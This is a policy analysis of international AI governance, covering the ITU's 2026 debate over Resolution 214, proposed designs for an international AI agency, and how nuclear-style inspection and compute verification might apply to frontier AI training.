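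By 2026 the American government had rejected global governance of AI in general, and it saw the ITU's resolutions as the place to act. In March, the United States (2026) asked members to leave the ITU's Constitution and Convention unchanged, arguing that they could change the organisation's policies more efficiently by revising resolutions. This makes practical sense, since a constitutional amendment needs more support and then national ratification.

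The American proposal for Resolution 214 followed on 25 October, according to the list in the United States' *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026), about two weeks before the conference opened. CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, an article by the telecommunications consultant Anthony Rutkowski, describes three changes. The United States wanted to:

- replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence"
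- remove references to shared concerns
- prohibit ITU work that supports AI governance, regulation or ethics.

The prohibition would have had the largest effect. The ITU trains officials in AI governance, advises governments on national AI strategies and helps run the secretariats of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. A strict reading of the prohibition could have ended all this work. Even technical standards would have been at risk, because regulators can use almost any technical test to regulate.

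The new term is harder to understand. The ITU does not work on superintelligence and mostly deals with topics like network software and speech quality. If members had taken the term literally, the resolution would no longer have covered most of the ITU's AI work. The change would have done little except cause confusion if they had treated it as a new name for AI.

The other five proposals came from the African Telecommunications Union, the European regional body CEPT, the Arab states, Australia, and a group of China, India and Viet Nam. Rutkowski calls them modest. The joint proposal from China, India and Viet Nam is notable because China and India are often rivals in technology. The European Union's position for the conference was also cautious. It supported the ITU's cooperation with other UN agencies, such as through AI for Good, on useful applications of AI, but only within the ITU's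 mandate. So even governments that opposed the American ban did not necessarily want the ITU to regulate AI.

The conference ended on 27 November. Of the ITU's 194 member states, 179 attended and 158 signed the Final Acts, which contain the conference's decisions, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. The revised text of Resolution 214 is not public. The ITU posted provisional Final Acts on the closing day but restricted them to authorised users.

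*ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (Arete News, 2026) reports that governments agreed to expand the ITU's AI work. *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) lists among the announced priorities the "secure and interoperable use of AI technologies", support for international AI standards and best practices, and help for developing countries to build skills.

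The announcement refers to AI and not to "super intelligence", so the American attempt to rename it probably failed. The fate of the proposed ban is less clear. The announcement supports standards, which a broad ban would have endangered, but it does not mention AI governance, regulation or ethics. It also connects the standards to "more efficient, resilient" ICTs, which sounds much like the 2022 limit. The word "secure" may mark a small step towards safety or may refer only to ordinary network security.

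The ITU has no clear mandate to set standards for frontier models unless its members have removed the phrase "related to telecommunications/ICTs" from the text or explicitly added the safety of AI models to it. A government with access to the Final Acts can quickly check for both changes, and whether the text forbids any kind of work.

### Radio waves, the internet and frontier AI

The ITU's history includes one of the world's most successful technical treaties and one of the most public failures. Both help show what its members might accept on AI.

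The ITU's success is the Radio Regulations, which date from 1906. They divide the radio spectrum into bands and assign each band to certain uses, such as broadcasting, aviation or satellites. Before a country starts using a frequency that could interfere with its neighbours' signals, it coordinates with them and notifies the ITU. ITU staff check the notice against the rules and record it in an international register, which gives the user a claim to protection from interference by later users. Governments revise the treaty at conferences every three or four years, and the revised rules are binding.

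The ITU has no inspectors or fines to enforce this. States mostly comply because they need each other's restraint. If two neighbours broadcast on the same frequency, listeners in both countries hear noise, and neither government gains much by refusing to cooperate. The damage is also immediate, and engineers can often trace the signal to its source.

The Radio Regulations are legally binding and effective among states that want working radios, but they offer little protection against a state that benefits from jamming. In 2024, after complaints from several European countries, the ITU's Radio Regulations Board urged Russia to stop satellite interference that appeared to come from its territory, but the Board could not punish anyone. In its positions for Doha, the Council of the EU was still worried about interference with satellite navigation, which endangers ships and aircraft.

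The failure happened in Dubai in December 2012, when governments met to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations, a 1988 treaty on how national telephone operators connect their networks and pay each other. Some governments wanted the new text to deal with spam and network security, and an attached resolution gave the ITU a role in discussing the internet. Supporters thought governments should have a larger say in the internet, which American companies and institutions dominated. The United States and many of its allies feared such language would help governments control what people read and write online. On the last day, 89 countries signed and 55 did not.

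The dispute has never fully ended. CircleID reported that before the Doha conference, some members wanted to renegotiate the telecommunication regulations and others wanted to stop reviewing them. The European Union opposed another conference like the one in Dubai. The ITU did not explain in its closing announcement how members had resolved the disagreement.

| | Radio spectrum | The internet in Dubai | Frontier AI |
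|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of refusing to cooperate | Immediate, and usually shared by both sides | Small for states that were happy with the existing arrangements | Uncertain and perhaps delayed, while the leader gains an advantage |
| Detecting a breach | Often possible from outside the country | Easy to see censorship, hard to agree whether it breaks a rule | Difficult without access to the developer |
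| Main disagreement | Who gets which frequency | How much power governments should have | Who leads, who may set limits and how much risk is acceptable |

Frontier AI is more like the dispute over the internet at the ITU's 2012 conference in Dubai than like the coordination of radio frequencies. One radio transmitter can interfere with another's signal, but a company that trains a more capable model does not automatically make its rival's model worse. A government that slows down its companies may fall behind. The American proposal for Doha also repeated the argument about whether the ITU should help governments control a technology that private companies had built.

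Some parts of AI do resemble radio. AI agents from different companies will need a common way to identify themselves to do business with each other, and a company that uses its own method will find fewer partners. Companies have a similar reason to adopt common formats for labelling AI-generated images. The ITU is well suited to setting such standards, and its members could probably agree on them even while they disagree on other matters.

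The comparison could also change if governments became convinced that losing control of an AI system would hurt everyone, including the country that built it. The 2026 breach of Hugging Face resembled radio interference more than a dispute over values, because one company's test damaged another company's service. If such incidents became common, the United States and China might each want the other to hold back. Checking that they did would still be harder than it usually is with radio, because a receiver can pick up a forbidden signal from across a border, but nobody outside a data centre can reliably tell whether a forbidden model is being trained there.

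## What an international AI agency would do

None of the UN's AI bodies has the authority to enter a data centre or halt a training run against the host government's wishes. People who want a body with these powers often call for "an IAEA for AI", but they use the phrase for very different things, and some related proposals would involve no policing. A government needs to know which design is being proposed before it can sensibly support or oppose it.

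### Sorting the proposals

Most of the designs date from 2023. In May of that year three leaders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, suggested an international authority on the IAEA pattern for the most powerful systems. Two months later, Google DeepMind (2023) presented four "institutional models", sorted by purpose:

- A Commission on Frontier AI would build agreement among governments about opportunities and risks.
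- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help states to apply them and perhaps monitor compliance.
- A Frontier AI Collaborative would be an international partnership of governments and companies. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, it could help underserved societies to benefit from the latest AI.
- An AI Safety Project would bring together leading researchers and engineers to work on technical safety.

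The UN has since created a body similar to the commission, the Scientific Panel. The governance organisation is the most contentious of the four because "monitoring compliance" could mean anything from reading a government's reports to searching its data centres.

A later literature review, *International AI institutions*, also sorts the options by function. It groups the IAEA with the World Bank and UNESCO as bodies that coordinate policy, but the IAEA also carries out inspections, which UNESCO does not. It is more useful here to sort the designs by how much power the body would have over a company that wants to train a model and over a government that supports that company.

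*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes an organisation that certifies countries. In *AI Needs UN Oversight*, published by Project Syndicate, the ethicist Peter Kirchschläger argues for a UN agency with a say in which AI products may be sold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban large training runs. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that considers superintelligence an extinction risk.

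| Design, from weakest to strongest | Proposal | Functions | Members | Means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint research laboratory | AI Safety Project, Google DeepMind, 2023 | Safety research | The states that pay for it, if it follows CERN | None |
| Certification of countries | Trager and colleagues, 2023 | Standards, checks on national regulators, technical help | Open to all states, perhaps after a start among a few | Members limit trade with uncertified countries |
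| Approval of products | Kirchschläger in Project Syndicate, 2024 | Promotion of safe and peaceful AI, protection of human rights, market approval | UN member states | Products without approval stay off the market |
| Inspection of developers | Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, 2023 | Inspections, audits, safety tests | Not specified | Limits on how developers deploy and secure their systems |
| Cap on training compute | Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Ban on large training runs, tracking of chips, limits on research | The United States and China first, then as many states as possible | Sanctions, and if necessary disruption of the forbidden project |

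This order reflects how much power the body itself has over a developer. Against a government that refuses to comply, certification could be stronger than inspection, because losing access to AI chips may hurt more than a critical report to the Security Council, where a permanent member can veto any response.

### A laboratory without authority

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, lets governments share the cost of machines that none of them would build alone. In an AI laboratory modeled on CERN, scientists from many countries could study how to make models safe. Under a more ambitious plan, governments would also move the development of the most capable models into the laboratory, so that companies and states no longer had to race each other.

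Trager and colleagues point out that such a laboratory would not govern the technology, although its research could help a regulator set safety standards. Like the Scientific Panel, it would depend on developers for access to the best models. Concentrating development there would end the race only if rival projects closed, and the laboratory would have no power to close them. Scher and colleagues list a cautious, globally monitored development project among the possible conditions for lifting their proposed ban.

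### Certifying countries instead of companies

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how well governments oversee their airlines, but it cannot ground a plane. The American aviation authority, however, assesses for itself whether other countries meet ICAO standards, and can bar airlines from countries that do not. A government that neglects air safety may therefore lose valuable routes, even though ICAO itself imposes no penalties.

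Trager and colleagues want an International AI Organization (IAIO) to do similar work for civilian AI. The IAIO would develop minimum standards with national regulators, check that each country had adopted them and could enforce them, and certify those that passed. Certified countries would refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell AI chips to those countries.

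In the stronger version, a country has to write these trade limits into its own law to get a certificate. This would solve a common problem with sanctions, where every government hopes that others will bear the cost of imposing them. Once the limits were in national law, governments would have to act together to avoid enforcing them.

Suppose a company in a certified country wants to train a model with more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that computers perform during training. Trager and colleagues use this figure as an example of a threshold. The case would go roughly like this:

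1. The company tells its national regulator before it starts. It describes the training method, the data and the hardware. The company also needs a licence of its own, for which it must show that its systems are secure and that it has followed earlier rules.
2. The company or an outside evaluator assesses the risks, and the regulator checks that the training really takes place on the declared hardware. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips must turn away unlicensed companies and report frontier training.
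3. The regulator can stop the project by refusing a licence, and it controls access to the finished model. The IAIO has no vote on the individual model and need not even know about it.
4. If the government refuses to regulate the company, the IAIO can withhold or withdraw the country's certificate. The other members then apply their trade limits.

A small state without a technical regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies directly. The agency would then do the checking in step 2, but the state would still have to impose any penalty.

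If the home government supports the training, nobody outside the country can physically stop it. The trade limits would work well against a medium-sized country that imports its chips and exports its software. They look much less credible against the United States, because other members would have to do without products that contain American AI, and those now include much of the world's business software. Trager and colleagues accept that if a few key markets left, others could follow and weaken the whole arrangement.

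The design also has two gaps. Import limits, like product standards, cannot restrict a model that a company uses only internally. And because the IAIO would cover only civilian AI, a government could exempt a project by putting it under its own military or intelligence services.

Trager and colleagues support their proposal with the record of similar bodies. Civil aviation had 41 accidents in 1944, the year governments founded ICAO, and 23 in 2019, although the number of passengers had grown many thousandfold. The Financial Action Task Force, which lists countries with weak controls on money laundering, reported that 76 percent of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36 percent in 2012. The figures show that governments will change their laws under this kind of pressure. They are weaker evidence that these bodies made flying safer or reduced money laundering, because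 better aircraft also prevented accidents, and Trager and colleagues concede that trends in money laundering are hard to measure.

### Approving products and inspecting developers

Kirchschläger's proposed International Data-Based Systems Agency would be closer to a medicines regulator. According to Project Syndicate, it would help decide which AI products get market approval, and would promote peaceful uses and respect for human rights. Such a regulator would deal with individual products, so a company could not rely on its government's good reputation. But it would usually become involved only after the company had trained the model, when somebody could already have stolen it or used it internally.

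Altman, Brockman and Sutskever proposed an international authority that could inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits, test whether the project met safety standards, and restrict how the developer deployed and secured the system. They wanted it to concentrate on existential risk and leave individual countries to decide matters such as what a chatbot may say.

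Their proposal was a few paragraphs long and left the hardest questions open, including who would appoint the inspectors and what would happen if a government turned them away. If the agency followed the IAEA's model, it would report the refusal to the Security Council. Trager and colleagues consider this too political and too slow for AI. They also note that under the main nuclear treaty, IAEA inspectors verify declarations only from states without nuclear weapons. An AI agency would have to start with the most powerful states, which face the lightest requirements under the nuclear system.

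### Capping training compute

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed banning AI systems that take more than an agreed amount of computation to develop. Governments would adopt the cap first, then negotiate an agency to enforce it. They would also prepare emergency plans, set up new channels of communication and protect whistleblowers. By September 2026 Miotti was blunter, urging governments in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) to act without waiting for another warning.

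Scher and colleagues worked out the idea in more detail. Their agreement sets two thresholds for new training runs:

- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without permission.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers need approval, and inspectors monitor the training.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal.

This design would ban training above the threshold at which the certification design requires a licence application. The ban would be strict even by 2025 standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released that January, took about four times the limit. Companies could keep using their existing models but could not train new ones above the limit.

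No one could give a company permission to go above 10^24 FLOP. For a smaller project of, say, 10^23 FLOP, the company would apply to the authorities of the coalition, the group of states that have joined the agreement. Inspectors would check that it used only approved methods, perhaps from a list. They would already be at the data centre, because the agreement bans keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

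A rough calculation shows why the chip limit is so low. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at a precision commonly used for training. Sixteen of them running at half that speed would perform 8 × 10^15 operations per second and need about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a small hidden cluster could not easily break the ban. But they would reach 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks, so inspectors could miss some training by small groups that legally requires approval.

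If a company broke the rules, its own government would be expected to stop it. If the government refused, the matter would go to the states that run the agreement. The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council. A technical body would coordinate verification, and both countries would also continue to use their own intelligence services. Member states would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions. If those failed, they could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project, a phrase broad enough to cover sabotage or military force.

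This could stop a small or medium-sized state. If the United States or China refused, the other could threaten to resume its training, and the agreement would probably collapse. Scher and colleagues recognise that leaders might have to weigh the danger of a rival's secret project against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

A limit on computing power also becomes less effective as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a developer would need only 10^22 FLOP, the level below which there are no checks, to match today's 10^24 FLOP model in a little over four years. A single breakthrough can speed this up. The transformer, the design behind current language models, saved as much computation as roughly two years of ordinary improvement.

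They therefore want to prohibit research that would lead towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could monitor the ban through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. This is far more intrusive than anything in the other designs, because governments would have to examine researchers' work, which they don't need to do to count chips. Without the research ban, though, the compute cap would need constant tightening until it reached ordinary computers, so anyone who supports the cap as a lasting solution has to accept some version of the ban and the intrusion it involves.

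### What leaders and experts asked for in autumn 2026

Several appeals in the autumn of 2026 brought these ideas back into the news. The people behind them asked for different things, and most asked for less than the headlines suggested.

*How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026), published in TIME on 17 September, argues that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, had already compared AI with the start of the nuclear age in *Elders urge global co-operation to manage risks and share benefits of AI*, a statement by The Elders, a group of former leaders that she chaired. Ahmet Üzümcü used to head the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

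Their two precedents point to different institutions, since nuclear governance centres on inspection while the rules on infectious disease rely mostly on governments reporting outbreaks. The OPCW, Üzümcü's former organisation, may be a better model than either. Its inspectors visit private chemical plants, including American and Chinese ones, and its convention bans chemical weapons for every member, whereas the main nuclear treaty lets five states keep their nuclear weapons.

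Four days later, the leaders of Norway and Finland presented a proposal at the UN. The 22 original signatories of the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) came from 20 countries and the European Commission. They made three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and enough access for independent evaluators.
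- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give all regions access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed.

The third request gives a cautious outline of an agency. To "enable" verification could mean supplying methods to national inspectors, and an institution that convenes states cannot stop a company. The thresholds would also depend on what a model can do, whereas Scher and colleagues base theirs on the computation used to train it. Capability is more closely tied to the danger, but a regulator can estimate computation before training begins, while some abilities become apparent only when somebody tests the finished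 model.

Quadratín's *Plantean ante la ONU crear organismo internacional para supervisar la IA* (2026), a Mexican news report, noted that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, India, Japan and South Korea were missing from the original list. Elsewhere in the UN week, AI came up in 128 of 194 national statements, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), but a White House adviser warned the Security Council against any drift towards global governance.

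The appeal by more than 100 experts, also in September, did not call for an international agency. They signed an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum that asked frontier companies to let outside evaluators work inside them. Human Resources Director's *Global AI governance body needed to address growing risks, expert says* (2026) covers it together with a separate article by Stan Karanasios, an Australian professor who does want a global body modelled on ICAO and the IAEA. The signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They set out conditions for a credible evaluation:

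- The evaluators are independent of the company and control what they publish.
- No payment depends on what they find.
- They have the same access as senior employees.
- The company may not retaliate against them.

These conditions are more precise than the "sufficient access" in the Norwegian and Finnish call, and the founders of an agency could copy them into its inspectors' terms of employment. But without a law or treaty, a company can decline. The signatories presented the evaluations as an addition to other kinds of oversight.

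The call's supporters followed up in Paris on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signatories as the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands, and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format. Companies would follow safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with oversight by those authorities and independent evaluation.

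This resembles the national half of the certification design. Nobody would check whether the national authorities did their job, and no country would lose trade if its authorities did not. But the signatories include companies that an agency would have to oversee, and a future certifying body could use the shared test results.

### The nuclear bargain and what AI could offer

Many countries accept IAEA inspections partly because they get something in return. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and admit inspectors, and in exchange they have the right to peaceful nuclear technology. The five recognised nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament. The IAEA's Statute already included a similar exchange, in which a country that receives the agency's help with a reactor also accepts checks on how it uses the reactor.

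The results have been good on the whole. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) opposes copying the model but calls the agency's inspections extraordinarily successful, except in Iraq in the late 1980s. However, technology sharing has also helped countries build weapons. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

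The exchange of technical help for inspections does not fit AI as well as it fits nuclear technology. In the nuclear case, the countries that wanted help were also the ones whose intentions worried the great powers, so the same government could receive a benefit and admit inspectors. In AI, the facilities that most need inspection are largely in the United States and China, which do not need help to get the technology. Inspections in a country such as Malawi would hardly change the risk from frontier models.

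Countries without frontier companies would still give something up. Under the compute cap, a university with a few dozen advanced chips would have to move them to a monitored facility. Under certification, a government would have to pay for a regulator and restrict its trade. It could reasonably ask for compensation, and the designs suggest several forms:

| Offer | Where it appears | How attractive it would be |
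|---|---|---|
| Access to models and computing power | The Frontier AI Collaborative, and Scher and colleagues for permitted uses | High for computing power, lower for models, since many are already for sale or free to download |
| Testing and oversight as a service | Trager and colleagues | High for small states that cannot hire their own experts |
| Access to certified markets | Trager and colleagues | High for countries that export software or import chips, low for others |
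| A vote on the rules | Trager and colleagues, through seats on the board for states without frontier companies | Depends on how many votes the leading states keep for themselves |

Oversight as a service looks like the most practical thing for an agency to offer. Many countries need the same tests of AI systems, so a shared team would cost less than dozens of national ones, and a ministry could use the results when buying a system. Providing computing power would be more popular but far more expensive, and the slow progress of the proposed Global Fund for AI suggests that an agency could not rely on donors.

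Equity is also part of the political case for an agency. *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, from the National University of Singapore, calls for a blueprint for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency and warns that AI will otherwise deepen divides in computing power, talent and bargaining power. But sharing some of AI's benefits could also spread its dangers, as civilian nuclear aid did in India. A supplier can stop delivering reactor fuel, but nobody can recall a model once others have copied it. The agency could keep the models on its own servers and let countries use them remotely, but those countries would then depend on whoever controlled the servers, and many of them want to escape that kind of dependence.

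An international AI agency would have to attract the United States and China by offering them security. Each would gain some assurance that the other was not secretly building a more dangerous AI system, and both would benefit if terrorists or hostile states found it harder to obtain one. The agency would therefore need one bargain between the two leading powers and another with everyone else. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also combined different promises to different groups, but its great powers already agreed that they did not want more countries to have nuclear weapons.

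### Objections to the designs

An agency that can halt AI development would hold a great deal of power. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse central control of chips, monitoring of training runs and tracking of researchers. They reply that the alternative is worse, because one to ten people at a private company might otherwise control a superintelligence. They also suggest limits on the agency's authority, joint control by several states and transparency rules.

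Their reply is convincing only to readers who already think superintelligence is likely soon. Anyone who doubts this would have to accept surveillance of scientists to prevent a concentration of power that may never happen. The plan also leaves most people under an Executive Council of two governments they did not elect. The certification design concentrates much less power, since national regulators keep control over companies, but it leaves the most powerful states freer to ignore the rules.

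Any design for the agency risks capture. A leading state could use the agency to learn a rival's secrets, or companies could shape the standards to suit themselves. To reduce these risks, Trager and colleagues would keep international staff away from the most advanced companies and let national regulators act as a "firewall". For the most sensitive matters, they point to the IAEA, which restricts foreign intelligence reports to a few employees and punishes leaks. Even so, they expect states to withhold some information that the agency would need to write good standards.

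To limit companies' influence, the proposed board would include technical experts, civil society groups, and states with and without frontier developers. One model for it is the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber and gives environmental, social and economic interests equal votes. Another is the IAEA, whose board reserves seats for the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology. The two models conflict, because equal votes make it harder for industry to dominate, while reserved seats give powerful states more influence to keep them from leaving.

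Companies have been involved in these proposals from the start. OpenAI's leaders proposed the inspecting agency, Google DeepMind publicised the four models, and two of the certification proposal's twelve authors worked at Microsoft. Those two wrote in a personal capacity, and regulators need people who understand the technology. But a large developer can afford licences and audits more easily than a small competitor, so a government should ask who would pay for each requirement.

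Another objection is that governments would set the rules before they understood the risk. Chatham House argued in 2023 that nuclear weapons posed a known and quantifiable danger from early on, as Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown. AI had no such event, and even after the incidents of 2026 experts disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is. *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, presents an alternative proposed by the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank. States would agree on how to define extreme risks, on minimum safeguards and on ways to respond together, without heavy regulation.

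Trager and colleagues answer that an agency can revise its standards, and that states should adopt binding minimums only once they agree on what the minimums should be. They suggest a private organisation or a public-private partnership, because it could change its rules faster than a treaty body. Since nobody can predict when a dangerous ability will appear, Scher and colleagues want to start with a low limit, which governments can relax later. If governments wait until somebody has trained a dangerous model, they will have to control how people use AI as well as how companies train it.

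Scher and colleagues keep their thresholds flexible by letting very few governments change them. A private standards body would be faster, but it would lose some of the legitimacy that comes from broad government oversight. Most countries will therefore probably have little say in an agency that can keep up with AI.

Scher and colleagues also propose a gradual route that starts with transparency and confidence-building and adds restrictions as political support grows. This would let governments learn before they commit themselves. But the early steps resemble what the UN and the Paris signatories are already attempting, so governments could take them all without ever creating an agency.

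## Whether nuclear-style verification would work for AI

An agency that certifies countries, inspects developers or caps training compute must check whether governments and companies are keeping their promises. None of the UN's existing AI bodies does this. Supporters of an AI agency usually point to the IAEA, whose inspectors have visited nuclear sites since the early 1960s. Some of its methods would suit AI well, but its hardest cases show how much inspectors depend on governments.

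### How nuclear safeguards work

Safeguards resemble a financial audit, with uranium and plutonium in place of money:

1. The state declares how much nuclear material each facility holds and reports whatever arrives, leaves or changes form.
2. Inspectors compare these reports with the operator's own records. They count containers, weigh some of them, measure their radiation and send samples to a laboratory.
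3. Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. If a seal is intact, inspectors usually don't have to measure the contents again.
4. The IAEA evaluates what it knows about each state and draws a conclusion every year.
5. If inspectors find a breach, the Director General takes it to the Board of Governors, a group of 35 member states. The Board can tell the state to put things right, and it reports non-compliance to the Security Council.

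Inspectors look for the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make a bomb, rather than trying to trace every gram. A significant quantity is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235. For low-enriched uranium, the usual reactor fuel, it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA (2025) aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month.

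Nuclear verification costs surprisingly little. The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allocates €171.4 million to it in 2026, about 39 percent of the operational budget. In 2024, IAEA inspectors carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. The agency maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

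The agency struggles to collect even this modest annual budget. The United States and China together owe 45 percent of it and increasingly pay late, according to Pearls and Irritations' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026). The EU put the unpaid dues for 2025 at €124.2 million, nearly a third of the total. If an AI agency divided its costs in a similar way, the two countries it most needed to inspect could also withhold much of its funding.

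### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Before 1991, inspectors mostly visited places that governments had declared. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors regularly found its declared material in order at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad. After the Gulf War, the Security Council gave the inspectors much wider powers. They discovered an undeclared weapons programme in which Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha.

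The IAEA's main response was the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that its Board approved in 1997. A state that accepts it must also declare related work that involves no nuclear material, such as making parts for enrichment centrifuges. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to collect microscopic traces of uranium. The EU (2026) considers Additional Protocols indispensable for credible assurance that a state has no undeclared material. In its review of 2025, the IAEA gave that assurance for 75 states.

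A state can refuse the Additional Protocol. According to the IAEA, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force in June 2025, but 47 of them had no Additional Protocol. A planned nuclear deal between the United States and Saudi Arabia leaves the protocol out, even though the deal would not bar Saudi Arabia from enriching uranium. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, still called the deal's inspection provisions "very satisfactory" (Murphy 2026, *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory' on inspections*).

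An AI treaty could repeat the mistake made in Iraq. Inspectors might monitor every declared data centre perfectly while a government trained a forbidden model elsewhere. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for verifying AI agreements and found that they focused more on known facilities than on finding hidden ones.

### What happened after the IAEA reported Iran

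In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz. The IAEA Board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006. After all five permanent members had agreed, the Council imposed its first sanctions that December, more than four years after the plant was revealed.

Syria escaped sanctions over its nuclear case. In 2011 the IAEA's Board reported it to the Security Council for building what was very likely a secret reactor, which Israel had bombed in 2007. Russia and China voted against the report, but no state has a veto on the Board. Both can veto resolutions in the Security Council, which took no action. According to Radio Farda, the agency's questions remained open until a new Syrian government helped to settle them.

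The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a way around the Security Council veto. The Council lifted its sanctions but agreed that they would return 30 days after a complaint unless it voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Iran's friends on the Council could not stop the sanctions from returning. France, Germany and the United Kingdom used the procedure in 2025. The *U.S. Statement* to the IAEA's Board refers to the return of restrictions under six earlier resolutions, although Russia and China dispute that the procedure was valid. An AI treaty could copy this idea, but the United States and China would have to agree in advance not to use their vetoes to shield themselves from penalties, which is much more than they gave up in 2015, when the sanctions were aimed at Iran.

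The sanctions did not get inspectors back into the main Iranian sites. Israel and the United States had attacked several of them in June 2025, and further fighting forced the IAEA to stop all its inspections in Iran in February 2026 (IAEA, 2026). By June 2026 it had inspected one power station again, but it had been shut out of the damaged sites for almost a year and no longer knew what had happened to the material there. Before the attacks, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent. That is about ten significant quantities, and the agency aims to detect the loss of one within a month.

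The Iranian government replied that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards legally untenable, according to the IAEA (2026). An interim peace accord with the United States in June 2026 was supposed to restore inspectors' access. Kelly (2026) reported in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* that Grossi said the accord did grant access, but an Iranian deputy foreign minister said there were no such plans. Inspectors can report that a government has shut them out, but they can't force it to readmit them.

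### What an AI inspector could count

AI has no equivalent of plutonium, but training a large model requires physical things that inspectors can count or measure:

- **Chips** are the closest match to nuclear material. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which estimated that the world had 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them.
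- **Data centres** are easy to find if they are large. One with 10,000 H100 chips needs big cooling machinery that looks odd on a building of its size. With 1,000 chips it can use the same kind of coolers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre shipping container.
- **Electricity use** reveals large sites because they run day and night. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts (MW).
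- **Training compute** is what most of the proposed treaties would limit, but nobody can see it from outside. Inspectors would have to calculate it from the number of chips, their speed and how long they worked, or get it from the operator's records.

The number of large sites looks manageable. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide. That estimate is probably too low, but it is close to the number of places IAEA inspectors visit. A treaty covering all sites above 0.1 MW would apply to 10,000 to 30,000 of them. Most data centres do little AI training, so inspectors could skip many, but they would first have to identify which ones.

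Existing laws mostly depend on what developers report. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that none of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom has set up an independent technical way to check such figures. The first benefit of an inspectorate could therefore be that someone other than the developer measures the training compute.

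### Which methods work today

Ansari rates 20 hardware-based methods by how close they are to use. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) also cover methods that rely on people. They argue that states should combine several independent checks, so that anyone trying to cheat would have to defeat them all. The table draws on both sources.

| Method | How it works | Readiness |
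|---|---|---|
| Cloud records | Providers report who uses large numbers of chips, and for how long | Usable now, but misses companies that own their chips |
| On-site inspection | Inspectors count chips and examine equipment, sometimes at short notice | Usable now, if the host lets them in |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Staff report secret projects or answer inspectors' questions | Usable now, with uncertain results |
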